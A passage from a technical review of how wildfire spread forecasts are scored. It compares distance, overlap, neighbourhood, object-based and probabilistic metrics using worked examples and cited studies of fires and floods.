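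Chakravarty (2025), in *Spatial Uncertainty Quantification in Wildfire Forecasting for Climate-Resilient Emergency Planning*, calls the Hausdorff distance "highly sensitive to noise and isolated mispredictions", and warns that the average can hide a large local error. The partial Hausdorff distance is a compromise that replaces the largest distance with a high percentile (*Binary Image Measures*, documentation for the R package SpatialVx). In the 1,000-hectare example, the false spot supplies only 3% of the forecast perimeter, so the 95th percentile distance would be zero. This is helpful if the spot is noise, but if it were instead a real fire that embers had started and the forecast had missed, the same percentile would hide the most important error.

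Unburnt islands cause a similar problem. Suppose a real fire left an island 50 m wide, 2 km inside its outer edge, and the forecast showed it as burnt. The island's edge is part of the observed perimeter, and the nearest forecast edge is 2 km away, so the Hausdorff distance is 2 km. SpatialVx measures between burnt cells instead of between edges. No point on the island is more than 25 m from burnt ground, so with this method the island accounts for a distance of at most 25 m. An analyst should report which version the software uses.

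Neither distance is defined when one of the maps is blank. Leaving those cases out of an average would remove the forecasts that missed the fire completely, so the analyst needs to count them separately.

### Published distances for fire forecasts

Funk measured the mean distance for models that predict where satellites will detect active fire the next day in the United States. An average of three neural networks had a mean distance of about 1.4 km, nearly four of the data set's 375 m pixels.

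Forecasts for a given year can score well on overlap and poorly on distance. The combined networks had their best average precision (0.60) in 2021, when their mean distance was worst (1.68 km), and their worst average precision (0.37) in 2019, when their mean distance was best (1.13 km). The size effect described earlier could explain both results if the 2021 fires were larger, but Funk did not test this.

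Chakravarty reports much smaller distances on the same data set, typically 56 to 64 m for the average distance and 156 to 166 m for the Hausdorff distance. Chakravarty recommends buffer zones of 20 to 60 m around predicted firelines for emergency planning. Funk objects that distances smaller than a pixel are difficult to interpret.

There are stronger reasons to doubt these distances, and the evidence is too weak for crews to plan around a 60 m buffer. A Hausdorff distance measured between pixels is either zero or at least one pixel, here 375 m, so 166 m can only come from smoothing the results or from a wrong conversion to metres. The paper also gives the area of one example fire as 5.2 acres, about a seventh of a single pixel, which suggests the conversion is wrong. Chakravarty also measured from the real fire only to the false alarms, not to the whole predicted fire, so the distances would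 not be comparable with Funk's even if the units were right.

A tolerance turns distances back into a score between 0 and 1. Ettahri and colleagues counted a predicted edge as correct if it lay within 90, 180 or 270 m of the observed edge, counted the observed edge in the same way, and combined the two shares as in F1. The neural network U-TAE beat another, U-Net, at all three tolerances. They also scored the predicted growth in bands, from the first 90 m beyond the previous perimeter to everything more than 360 m away. Both networks did worse farther out. That is a serious weakness, since the long runs are the ones that catch people by surprise. (Neighbourhood methods apply a tolerance to burnt areas instead of edges.)

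### Baddeley's delta metric

Baddeley's delta metric limits the influence of a stray spot by capping every distance. The analyst takes points all over the map, not only on the perimeters, and asks how far each one is from the observed edge and from the forecast edge. If the two perimeters are identical, the two distances are the same everywhere. Let d(x, A) be the distance from point x to the nearest part of perimeter A, and c the cut-off distance. Then:

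**Δ = [average over all x of |min(d(x, A), c) − min(d(x, B), c)|ᵖ]^(1/p)**

The power p is usually 2. A higher power gives more weight to the worst places.

For the valley fire without the false spot, with points every kilometre and a cut-off of 2 km, the calculation is:

| Kilometre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To observed edge, capped | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
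| To forecast edge, capped | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 14. Dividing by 11 points and taking the square root gives a delta of 1.13 km.

If the map extends to kilometre 20, the ten extra points all have a difference of zero, and delta falls to 0.82 km. Delta shares this weakness with kappa, since empty land at the edge of the map improves both scores. On this longer map, adding the false spot at kilometre 18 raises delta only to 0.98 km, whereas the Hausdorff distance rose sixfold.

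In the 2015 conference paper *Thoughts on spatio-temporal uncertainty metrics*, Huston, Miller and colleagues avoid this by using only points within the cut-off distance of either perimeter. They chose the metric for Spark, an Australian fire simulator. They wanted a computer to run many simulations with different winds and fuels, compare each with the observed perimeter, and keep the inputs that gave the best match. This required a single number that responds to errors in a fire's size, position and rotation.

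They also wanted a true distance, which is zero only for identical shapes, is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. They rejected most area-based scores because these fail when the shapes don't overlap. They favoured Baddeley's metric partly because it needs little extra computing, since Spark already calculates the distance from each point to the fire front to move the front. The metric also doesn't need a continuous outline or equal numbers of points on the two shapes, which helps when smoke hides part of the perimeter.

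The choice is sensible, but the metric has a limited range when fires don't overlap. Once two fires are more than twice the cut-off distance apart, moving them farther apart does not change delta. With a 2 km cut-off, a forecast 5 km away gets the same delta as one 50 km away, so at those distances delta can't guide an automated search for better inputs. The cut-off therefore has to be larger than the errors the analyst hopes to correct.

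Restricting the points can also make delta fall when a false spot is added. In the valley example, with distances still capped at 2 km, delta drops from 1.13 to 1.12 km because the spot brings in five new points whose average squared difference is a little below that of the rest. An analyst comparing several forecasts of one fire could avoid this by using the same set of points for all of them.

Huston and colleagues accept that delta is hard to interpret by itself, and they used pictures instead when they asked fire specialists for comments. The specialists were not convinced by a simulated fire that looked like a rounded blob. One explained that real fires form fingers, which the modellers had not known they should reproduce.

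### When Dice and the Hausdorff distance disagree

*Random Forest-Informed Cellular Automaton for Large-Scale Wildfire Spread Modelling* reports both Dice and the Hausdorff distance for simulations of Canada's 2023 fire season on a 5 km grid. Its basic model, a cellular automaton, simulates fire spreading only between neighbouring cells. The main model adds daily fire probabilities from a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

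| Model | Dice | Hausdorff distance | Area error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton alone | 0.063 | 55 km | −5,925 km² |
| Automaton with random spread | 0.048 | 59 km | −5,975 km² |
| Automaton with random forest | 0.988 | 94 km | +1,500 km² |

The model with almost perfect overlap has by far the largest Hausdorff distance. The paper concludes that the model's boundaries agree less well than the overlap suggests, and that readers should consider both measures. A plausible explanation is that the random forest can start a fire in a cell with no burning neighbours. One such cell far from any real fire would be enough to produce a distance of 94 km while hardly affecting Dice.

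However, the areas in the table are inconsistent. The paper describes the automaton's fire as confined to a small region near the ignition zone. If all of that region also burnt in the real fire, the overlap and area error imply an observed area of 6,125 km². A simulation 1,500 km² larger than that could not have a Dice above 0.89. A Dice of 0.988 with that area error would require an observed area of at least 64,000 km². The team may have scored the models against different observed areas, in which case neither column can be used to rank them fairly. The paper also describes its Hausdorff distance as an average over the days of the simulation, while Dice is the value at the end.

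Dice and the Hausdorff distance rank the paper's seven spread settings for the main model in nearly the same order. As the simulated fire spreads more strongly, Dice drops from 0.988 to 0.331 and the distance grows from 94 to 144 km. The one exception is that a fixed setting of 100 m a day has a higher Dice than a setting based on predicted median spread (0.974 against 0.957) but also a longer distance (98 km against 96 km). That 2 km difference is less than half a grid cell, so it shouldn't be used to choose between the settings.

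### Bearing, forward spread and area

Fire managers are more likely to ask which way a fire will run, and how far, than what its Hausdorff distance is. When the Australian Bureau of Meteorology compared simulators for the fire agencies, it first held a workshop to find out what their staff wanted to know. In *User-oriented evaluation of fire spread predictions*, Ebert, Faggian and colleagues report that managers wanted to know which simulator was best. Fire behaviour analysts wanted to know how accurately each one predicted area, rate of spread and direction, and how sensitive it was to its inputs. Developers wanted to separate errors in the model from errors in the weather data.

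Fox-Hughes and colleagues therefore used one summary score, the threat score (Jaccard index), and three measures that describe the error:

| Measure | Formula | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Threat score | H/(H + M + F) | 1 |
| Bearing error | Simulated bearing − observed bearing | 0° |
| Forward spread error | Simulated forward distance − observed forward distance | 0 km |
| Burnt area error | Simulated area − observed area | 0 ha |

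The bearing is the main direction the fire has run. The team found it by dividing the compass into sectors and weighting them, then measured the forward distance as the fire's greatest extent in that direction. They measured the bearing error from 0° to 180°, so bearings of 350° and 10° differ by 20°, not 340°.

Suppose a fire runs 10 km due east, on a bearing of 90°, and the forecast has it running 12 km on a bearing of 105°. The bearing error is 15° and the forward spread error is 2 km. The predicted head of the fire is about 3.5 km from the real one, more than the forward spread error, because that error compares two lengths measured in different directions. The analyst should report both errors and say that the forecast pointed too far south, because a crew can't tell from the size of the angle alone which flank is in danger.

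These measures suit a fire with a single run. They don't give a meaningful bearing for a fire that spreads evenly in all directions. If a fire runs east and then turns north after a wind change, each run needs its own bearing. Forward spread is also hard to judge when the bearing is wrong, because the simulated fire may have crossed different fuel and terrain than the real fire did.

Fox-Hughes and colleagues point out that area errors also need interpreting, since predicting twice the real area means something different for a 3-hectare fire than for a 3,000-hectare one. Errors in hectares relate more closely to damage and firefighting effort, while ratios are easier to compare between fires of different sizes.

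### Four simulators on ten Australian fires

The team tested Australis, Prometheus, four versions of Phoenix and three configurations of Spark. Agency staff chose ten fires with runs of roughly 6 to 12 hours. Crews had done little to suppress these fires, which avoided the problem of scoring defended ground.

Each simulator first ran with the best available estimate of every input. To test sensitivity, the team then changed one input at a time. They varied the ignition time by up to 30 minutes either way, the ignition point by up to 200 m and the fuel load by up to 20%. For the weather, they used real errors from forecasts for nearby weather stations. With 20 values for each of ten inputs, plus the baseline, Phoenix and Spark ran 201 times per fire. Staff had to run the other two simulators by hand, so Australis had only about 16 altered runs per fire, and Prometheus had 16 on the one Tasmanian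 fire for which it had suitable fuel data.

The published case study is the State Mine fire, which eventually burnt more than 55,000 hectares. The simulations covered its first 4 hours and 23 minutes, from noon on 16 October 2013, and used a weather forecast from 17:00 the day before. Every simulator spread the fire too fast, and most spread it in the wrong direction.

Australis had the best threat score, partly because its total burnt area was close to the real one. But its bearing error was worse than those of Spark and the later versions of Phoenix. An agency that compared only overlap would have chosen Australis, even if it most needed an accurate direction. Fox-Hughes and colleagues add that the Australis version they tested could only use winds from fixed compass points, which may have raised its threat score on this fire by chance.

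The other simulators had a high POD and a lower success ratio (1 − FAR), as expected, because their simulated fires were much too large. When the team varied the wind direction, for most simulators at least 19 of the 20 simulations covered most of the real fire. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a simulated fire that spreads too far in every run will cover a large area whatever the wind direction.

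The team also coloured each simulator green if it did better than the median and pink if it did worse. Managers can answer their question quickly with such a chart, but the best of several poor forecasts still appears in green. The team's performance diagram doesn't have this problem.

Across the ten fires, no simulator was clearly better than the others, and none did well on all or even most of them. Ebert and colleagues also report that every simulator over-predicted some fires and under-predicted others. The evaluation therefore gave agencies no good reason to use one simulator everywhere. It doesn't prove that the simulators are equally good, because ten fires, many of them extreme, were too few to show which simulator suits which fuel or weather, and two of the four simulators had far fewer runs.

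### Errors in each direction from the ignition point

A single bearing can't show that a forecast was too slow to the north and too fast to the east. Fujioka (2002) developed a method that can, by comparing the real and simulated fires in each direction. From the ignition point, the analyst draws a line at every angle θ and measures the distance to the observed perimeter, r(θ), and to the simulated one, R(θ). Fujioka, in *Case Study of an Integrated Weather/Fire Spread Modeling Application*, defines two errors:

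**Difference = r(θ) − R(θ)**

**Ratio = r(θ)/R(θ)**

A ratio of 1.5 to the north means the real fire spread 50% farther north than the simulated one. Other versions use the ratio of the areas of narrow sectors instead of the ratio of distances. A sector's area grows with the square of its length, so the same error would give a ratio of 2.25.

The ratios are informative when plotted, but their average is misleading. Suppose a simulated fire burns 100 hectares in each of four sectors, while the real fire burns 50, 150, 50 and 150. The area ratios are 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so their average is 1, the score for a perfect forecast, even though the Dice coefficient is at most 0.75. Filippi and colleagues warn that overestimates and underestimates can cancel in this way. One way to prevent this is to average the absolute values of the logarithms of the ratios, which gives a typical error of a factor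 of 1.7 in this example.

The method also works only if both fires start at the same point and have simple shapes. Filippi and colleagues could not calculate the ratios for a fire simulated in the wrong place, or for the Lançon-Provence fire, whose outline was too complex. The ratios can also be extreme where the fire barely moved. If the back of the fire spread 60 m and the simulation gave 20 m, the ratio is 3, though the error is only 40 m.

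Fujioka hoped to use the ratios to correct forecasts while a fire was still burning, and tried this on the Bee Fire, which burnt 3,848 hectares of southern California in 1996. Observers had recorded its perimeter about 10, 45 and 105 minutes after ignition. Fujioka measured the ratios at 10 minutes, then multiplied the simulated growth in each direction by the corresponding ratio to predict the perimeter at 45 minutes. The correction made the forecast worse because the fire's behaviour changed between the two times. All the simulations in that test spread too far east and failed to reproduce a sudden run to the north-west.

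Fujioka got a better result by replacing the forecast wind with an analysis based on observations from the day of the fire. The simulation improved to the north and north-east but over-predicted even more to the north-west, which a single overlap score would not have shown. The test covers less than an hour of one fire, so it doesn't rule out corrections that assume a simulator will repeat its last error, but it does show that the assumption is risky.

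### Weighting by homes and roads

All these measures treat every hectare of ground, or every metre of edge, as equally important. People who use the forecasts do not. Suppose a fire burns over 1,000 hectares that contain 250 homes, and two forecasts make these errors:

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 900 ha, 50 homes | 800 ha, 250 homes |
| Misses | 100 ha, 200 homes | 200 ha, no homes |
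| False alarms | 100 ha, no homes | 200 ha, 50 homes |
| Dice by area | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Dice by homes | 0.33 | 0.91 |

Forecast A is better by area, but it left out a suburb. The analyst can also calculate POD by counting homes instead of hectares in the usual formula, which gives 0.20 for forecast A and 1 for forecast B. An evacuation planner would therefore much prefer B, even though following it would have meant evacuating 50 households unnecessarily.

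Distances can be weighted as well. The analyst can measure the error at the edge of each town, or weight each stretch of perimeter according to the number of people nearby, instead of averaging the error around the whole perimeter. For the 1,000-hectare fire at the start of this section, the forecast that was 892 m to one side could be the worse of the two if a town lay on the side it left out. The forecast that was 688 m too wide all round might wrongly put a town inside the fire if the town lay just beyond the real perimeter.

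Roads are harder to weight, because their value depends on where they lead. Weighting them by length would give little importance to a 200 m stretch of the only road out of a valley. It is better to check whether the forecast correctly showed which escape routes the fire would cut, and when.

Scores weighted by homes are unstable when a fire threatens only a few homes, and undefined when neither the forecast nor the fire reaches any. A home inside the perimeter may also survive, so the score measures the accuracy of warnings rather than damage. A developer who tuned a simulator on homes alone would learn little from the forest where most of the fire burnt. The analyst should choose the weights before seeing the results, as with β in the F-beta score, and publish the unweighted scores too.

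## Neighbourhood, object-based and probability scores

Suppose a fire burns 1,000 hectares, including a 100-hectare run up one valley. Two forecasts get the main fire right, but one puts the run in the next valley and the other predicts no run.

| Forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run in the wrong valley | 900 ha | 100 ha | 100 ha | 0.90 |
| No run | 900 ha | 100 ha | 0 | 0.95 |

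A forecast that predicts a run in the wrong valley gets a lower Dice score than one that predicts no run. Dice counts a miss in the valley that burnt and a false alarm in the valley that didn't, though the forecaster made only one mistake. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

The double penalty discourages detailed forecasts. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How Neighbourhood Scores Reflect Forecast Error*, shows that a forecast can score better on squared error by being smoother than reality. If the correlation between forecast and observed rain is 0.6, the best-scoring forecast has 60% of the real variation. A fire modeller who tunes a simulator on Dice has a similar reason to leave fingers out of the predicted perimeter.

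Rainfall forecasters face location errors more often than fire forecasters, because a model can predict a thunderstorm well and still put it 10 km away. They have developed scores that compare neighbourhoods or whole objects instead of single cells. Both kinds of score can be used on fire maps, though neither was designed for them.

### The fractions skill score

Roberts and Lean, in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events* (2008), wanted to know whether finer weather models gave better rain forecasts, and over what distances. They reasoned that a forecast with little skill at single points could still be useful over a river catchment. Their fractions skill score (FSS) compares how much of each neighbourhood is wet on the two maps. For a fire, the analyst:

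1. puts both maps on the same grid and marks each cell 1 if it burnt and 0 if it didn't;
2. centres a square window, n cells wide, on every cell, and calculates the fraction of the window that burnt on the observed map (o) and on the forecast map (p);
3. squares the difference between the two fractions at each cell and adds up the results;
4. divides this total by the sum of the squared fractions, and subtracts the answer from 1.

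**FSS = 1 − Σ(o − p)² / Σ(o² + p²)**

The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The denominator is the largest error those two sets of fractions could produce, which occurs when no window contains burnt ground from both maps.

When the window is a single cell, the FSS is the Dice coefficient. Every fraction is then 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing. The difference o − p is zero at hits and correct negatives, and its square is 1 at misses and false alarms, so the top of the fraction is M + F. On the bottom, the observed map contributes H + M and the forecast map H + F:

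FSS = 1 − (M + F)/(2H + M + F) = 2H/(2H + M + F) = Dice

An analyst who has reported Dice has therefore already reported the FSS at its finest scale. Like Dice, the FSS ignores empty land, because a window with no fire on either map adds zero to both sums. (Windows that overlap the edge of the map need care, so the map should extend well beyond both fires.)

A simpler way to allow for small displacements is upscaling, which averages both maps onto larger cells before comparing them. Ebert, in *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts*, notes that upscaling treats a forecast as useful if it has the same average value as the observations. But the result can depend on where the larger cells' boundaries fall, which the FSS avoids by centring a window on every cell of the original grid.

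### A strip displaced by one cell

Suppose a long strip of fire, one cell wide, burns down column 3 of a grid, and the forecast puts it in column 4. With a single-cell window nothing overlaps, so the FSS is 0. With a three-cell window, the calculation across any row is:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed fraction | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast fraction | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
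| Squared difference | 0 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 0 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2/9 and the sums of squares to 6/9, so the FSS is 1 − 2/6 = 0.667. With a five-cell window, each strip spreads over five columns, four of them shared by both strips, so the FSS is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80.

For a strip displaced by d cells, the general rule is that the FSS is zero until the window is wider than d, and then:

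**FSS = 1 − d/n**

A forecast that omitted the strip would score zero with every window. A misplaced run therefore scores better than no run once the window is wider than the displacement. This reverses the ranking in the valley example if we score the run alone.

### The "useful scale" and its critics

The FSS usually rises as the window widens, so a forecaster needs some way to decide when it is high enough. Roberts and Lean proposed a target that depends on s, the share of the map where the event occurred:

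**Target = 0.5 + s/2**

They describe this target as halfway between the score of a random forecast, which is s at the scale of a single cell, and a perfect 1. The smallest window that reaches the target is the "useful scale". In the strip example, if the strip covers very little of the map, the FSS reaches 0.5 when the window is twice as wide as the displacement. Half the useful scale therefore estimates the forecast's displacement.

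The target is still in use. *Boundary-layer scheme selection outweighs microphysics in WRF simulations* (2026) applied it to extreme rain in Kerala. There, 35.9% of grid points had more than 50 mm a day, which raised the target to 0.679.

Antonio and Aitchison (2023), in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, argue that the target is a poor test of skill. The target was originally described as the score of a forecast that gives every cell the same probability, s. They show, as Gregor Skok had noticed in 2015, that the formula doesn't follow from this description, because it uses the uniform forecast in the numerator and a random yes/no forecast in the denominator. If a fire burns a tenth of the map, a uniform forecast has an FSS of 0.18, while the target is 0.55.

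They recommend comparing the FSS with that of a random forecast at the same window width:

**Random FSS = 2s² / [2s² + s(1 − s)/n² + v]**

Here v is the variance of the observed fractions, which falls as the window widens. They tested this baseline on rain forecasts for East Africa. One forecast reached the usual target with a window about 2,000 km wide, but at that width its fractions were strongly negatively correlated with the observed ones. It beat the random forecast only with windows narrower than about 200 km. Another forecast beat the random one at every width but didn't reach the usual target until the window was about 100 km wide, so anyone applying the usual rule would have dismissed its finer detail as useless.

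Their objection doesn't apply to measuring displacement, for which they accept that the usual target works well.

The target is also a problem for fire maps because it depends on the extent of the map, even though the FSS itself does not. A 1,000-hectare fire has a target of 0.55 on a 10,000-hectare map and 0.75 on a 2,000-hectare one. Our original forecast, with a Dice of 0.727, would be "useful" at single-cell scale on the larger map but not on the smaller one.

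The target is also very easy to reach when the analyst scores the whole fire. On a large map, a forecast of no growth reaches it at single-cell scale if the fire less than triples in size. Antonio and Aitchison suggest persistence as another possible baseline. For an existing fire, persistence is harder to beat than a random scatter of burnt cells.

### Fires of the wrong size, and speckled forecasts

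A very wide window hides errors of position but not errors of size. If the window is large enough to cover the whole map from any cell, the FSS depends only on the area bias, b:

**FSS at the widest window = 2b/(1 + b²)**

As the neighbourhood widens, the fractions skill score approaches a limit that is 1 for a forecast fire of the right size anywhere on the map, and 0.8 for one with twice or half the observed area. On a large map, a forecast can cover up to about 3.7 times the observed area and still reach the target for useful skill at some neighbourhood width. Reports of a useful scale should therefore include the area bias.

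With narrower windows, the FSS can favour over-prediction, as Dice does. Antonio shows that, all else being equal, the best-scoring forecast usually predicts the event too often. The effect is largest when the forecast correlates poorly with the observations and fades when the windows are very wide. *Cumulus parameterization controls simulated rainfall more than microphysics* (2026) reports a case where a wider window helped. One model configuration produced too much heavy rain over the Himalaya and had the better POD, 0.681 against 0.526, but the other had the better FSS once the window was at least three grid points wide.

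Rainfall forecasters can remove the size error by comparing the same fraction of each map, such as the wettest 5%. This method doesn't work for a burnt/unburnt map because it has no amounts to rank. If the simulator provides arrival times, the analyst can use the arrival-time contour that encloses the same area as the observed fire, but this tests only the forecast fire's position and shape.

For events that are truly yes or no, Antonio suggests the Brier divergence skill score. It has the same numerator as the FSS but divides by the error of a fixed reference forecast. Predicting too much or too little fire can't improve the score, all else being equal, though the score favours smooth forecasts more than the FSS does.

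Random speckle can also raise the FSS. *A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* (2022) reports that small-scale noise inflated the score at intermediate window widths. Fire simulators that ignite cells at random can produce similar speckle, so a high FSS is worth checking against the map before crediting it to the model.

### Flood areas and flood edges

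Hooker and colleagues applied the FSS to floods on the rivers Wye and Lugg after Storm Dennis hit Britain in February 2020. They compared forecasts on a 25 m grid with a flood outline from satellite radar, scoring the whole flooded area and then only the cells along its edge. Flood maps resemble fire maps more than rain maps do, because they usually show one large connected area with an uncertain edge.

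On the Lugg, every forecast made up to six days ahead passed the target for the whole flood at single-cell scale. None passed the target for the flood's edge with a one-cell or three-cell window, but most of those made within five days of the flood did with a five-cell window. On the Wye, forecasts made within five days of the flood had a whole-flood FSS above 0.8 at single-cell scale, and most passed the target for the edge with a three-cell window.

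Hooker and colleagues estimated the average displacement of the edge as half the window width, which gives 62.5 m on the Lugg and 37.5 m on the Wye. These figures are better read as upper limits, because the window can only be an odd number of cells wide. Under the strip rule, an edge that fails with a three-cell window and passes with a five-cell window is displaced by between 37.5 and 62.5 m.

The whole-flood scores would have suggested that the Lugg forecasts had no error larger than a cell. The edge scores showed an error of about two cells and gave it in metres, which is more useful to someone deciding which streets to clear.

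The day-ahead forecast for the Wye also supports the earlier warning about the Peirce skill score. It predicted too much flooding, and its FSS and critical success index fell, but its Peirce score rose. POD was about 0.90, and the false alarm rate was only 0.03 because the dry part of the map was so large.

The team also mapped the errors. For each cell, they widened the window until the forecast and observed fractions agreed closely enough, allowing a larger difference in wider windows. They coloured over-predicted cells blue and under-predicted cells red, with darker shades for cells that needed wider windows. A pale fringe means the forecast edge is slightly misplaced, and a dark patch means the forecast put flooding in the wrong place or missed a flooded area. At Hereford, one red patch in the city centre appeared in forecasts at every lead time. The team suspected the cause was water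 running off the streets, which their river model doesn't simulate.

Such a map would suit fires well because it would distinguish a thin strip of false alarms around a perimeter from a tongue of predicted fire up a valley, which Dice can't do.

### The fractions skill score on fires

At least one fire study has used the FSS. *Dynamic Wind Effect on Fireline Intensity in Rugged Terrain* (2023) simulated an Australian mountain fire and listed an FSS for each run beside the usual target. For one stage of the fire, every run scored 0.56 or 0.57, above the target of 0.51, and so counted as useful. But these runs are hard to call useful for a warning, because their POD was only about 0.36. They had almost no false alarms but missed nearly two-thirds of the ground that burnt.

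Those results are for the burnt area and give one value per run. No fire study appears to have repeated Hooker and colleagues' comparison of the whole area with the edge over a range of windows. The closest are two tests described earlier, the Canadian test with a tolerance for edges and the benchmark with a tolerance for errors in time or place.

The edge version would be worth trying because it avoids the effect of fire size. Suppose a forecast perimeter lies 100 m outside the true one all the way round, on a grid of 25 m cells. Dice is 0.95 for a round fire of 1,000 hectares and 0.98 for one of 10,000 hectares, as in the earlier table. The edge is four cells out in both cases, so its FSS is about 0.43 with a seven-cell window and 0.56 with a nine-cell window. The useful scale is nine cells, or 225 m, and half of that is 113 m, which is close to the true error for either fire.

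A wide window can also hide an important mistake. If a forecast puts the fire on the wrong bank of a river, 200 m from where it burnt, a 500 m window treats it as a near miss, even though it is a false alarm for people living on that bank and a missed warning for those on the other. The analyst should choose the window size to suit the decision the forecast supports.

### Comparing fires as objects

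Object-based methods measure features a person would notice when comparing the forecast and observed maps, such as a storm that is too large or too far east. Roberts and Lean consider these methods useful for showing how well a model represents particular features. Their drawback is that the forecast has to be good enough for someone to tell which predicted object corresponds to which real one.

The Method for Object-based Diagnostic Evaluation (MODE), which Christopher Davis and colleagues published in 2006, smooths each map and keeps the areas above a threshold as objects. It measures each object's centre, area, orientation and shape, then scores how closely every forecast object resembles every observed one. Pairs with a high enough score count as matches, and the analyst can examine how the two objects in each pair differ.

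Most of the object-based method is unnecessary for a single fire, because each map has only one object and the two clearly correspond. The method then only lists differences in position, area and direction, much like the bearing, forward spread and area errors in the Australian comparison. The smoothing may do harm, since it can erase a narrow finger or join a spot fire to the main one.

The distance between centres is an especially weak measure for a growing fire, because the observed and forecast perimeters both include the ground already burned, which keeps their centres close together. Suppose a 1,000-hectare fire makes a 200-hectare run to the north, but the forecast puts an equal run to the south. If the centres of the two runs are 6 km apart, the centres of the full perimeters are only 1 km apart.

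SAL, which Heini Wernli and colleagues published in 2008, summarises a rainfall forecast with three numbers, each of which is zero for a perfect forecast:

- **Structure** compares the typical size and peakedness of the rain areas. It is positive if the forecast areas are too large or too flat.
- **Amplitude** is the difference between the forecast and observed totals, divided by their average.
- **Location** is the distance between the two centres of mass, divided by the longest distance across the map, plus a term for how widely the separate rain areas are scattered.

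For one connected fire, only two of SAL's three components are independent. SAL measures the size of a rain area by dividing its total rainfall by its peak. On a burnt/unburnt map the peak is always 1, so this gives the burnt area, and structure equals amplitude. Both are 0.18 for our original forecast of 1,200 hectares against 1,000. The scatter term in location is zero because there is only one object. SAL therefore measures only the area error and the distance between centres, and adding empty land to the map improves the distance score.

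SAL can also give a perfect score to a bad forecast. Suppose the real fire is an ellipse running north–south, four times as long as it is wide, and the forecast is the same ellipse rotated 90 degrees about its centre. All three SAL components are zero, while Dice is 0.31. MODE would at least show the error in orientation.

Object-based scores are more useful when a fire breaks up. If a 900-hectare fire has started a separate 100-hectare spot fire and the forecast shows a single 1,000-hectare fire, amplitude is zero but structure is 0.20, which indicates that the forecast has too few pieces. MODE could also match separate patches of a day's growth, so that an analyst could identify which runs were forecast. It would need rules for patches that merge, since two runs on one map may be a single run on the other.

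### What a single perimeter leaves out

The double penalty arises because a single forecast must place the fire in one valley. An ensemble can give each valley a probability, but many studies then reduce it to one perimeter to calculate Dice, or they score one representative member, as in the test of a fast model that produced 200 versions of each fire.

Either choice discards information about confidence. At a 50% threshold, a forecast that gives a hillside a 51% chance of burning and one that gives it a 99% chance both place it inside the perimeter. The threshold that gives the best Dice score also depends on how predictable the fire is.

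A representative member has a realistic shape but leaves out the other possible outcomes. Suppose 100 hectares are certain to burn, and the northern and southern flanks, 300 hectares each, each have a 40% chance of burning. The 50% probability perimeter includes neither flank. A single member might include only the northern one, which would give a crew on the southern flank no warning.

A burn-probability map would warn both crews, but it doesn't show how often both flanks burn together. The same map could come from an ensemble in which the two flanks never burn in the same simulation, or from one in which they burn together 40% of the time. The fire never exceeds 400 hectares in the first case but may reach 700 in the second. A planner who needs the total area should use the individual simulations.

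### The Brier score

Overlap scores compare one outline with another, so they can't be applied to a probability map directly, as Allaire, Filippi and Mallet (2018), in *Generation and evaluation of ensemble simulations of wildfire spread for probabilistic forecast*, point out. They used the Brier score instead, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened:

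**Brier score = average of (o − p)²**

For each cell, o is 1 if it burnt and 0 if it didn't, and p is the share of simulations in which it burnt. A perfect score is 0. The same sum appears in the numerator of the FSS, which Roberts (2007) introduced as a Brier score for comparing fractions.

The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe. If a cell has a 40% chance of burning, reporting 40% gives an average penalty of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24, compared with 0.40 for reporting 0% and 0.60 for reporting 100%. Dice is not strictly proper, because a forecaster can often improve the score by marking a hillside with a 40% chance of burning as certain to burn.

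Reducing a probability map to a yes/no perimeter can increase the squared error. The 1,200-hectare map from the discussion of over-prediction gives 100 hectares a 90% chance of burning, 200 hectares 60%, 300 hectares 40% and 600 hectares 20%. If exactly those shares burn, the map's squared errors add up to 225 hectares. A perimeter's squared error is its misses plus its false alarms, which total 330 hectares for the perimeter at a 50% threshold and 390 for the 600-hectare perimeter with the best Dice.

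The FSS can also take probabilities as input, and *A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* found that this version didn't seem to reward noise. It does, however, reward exaggerated probabilities. At single-cell scale, the same map has an FSS of 0.667. Raising its probabilities to 100%, 84%, 56% and 28% lifts the FSS to 0.70, even though the squared error worsens to 249 hectares.

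### How unburnt land flatters the Brier score

Every cell that nobody expected to burn, and that didn't, adds a zero to the average. For a yes/no forecast the Brier score is just 1 minus accuracy, so it inherits the problem described earlier for accuracy. The usual remedy is a skill score:

**Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / Brier score of a reference forecast**

A common reference gives every cell the same probability, equal to the share of the map that burnt. (A real forecaster couldn't have known this share in advance.) A skill score above zero beats the reference. For our probability map, with 450 hectares burnt, the results are:

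| Map | Brier score | Skill against a constant probability | Skill against a blank map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 ha | 0.188 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 ha | 0.023 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 ha | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Brier score of the same forecast becomes almost perfect as the map grows. The usual skill score is better but still depends on map size when the map's margin is small. Skill against a blank map, which predicts no fire anywhere, stays at 0.50, because the blank map's squared error equals the burnt area and map size cancels. This reference is convenient for comparing fires on maps of different sizes. When scoring growth, it is the no-growth forecast.

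### Reliability

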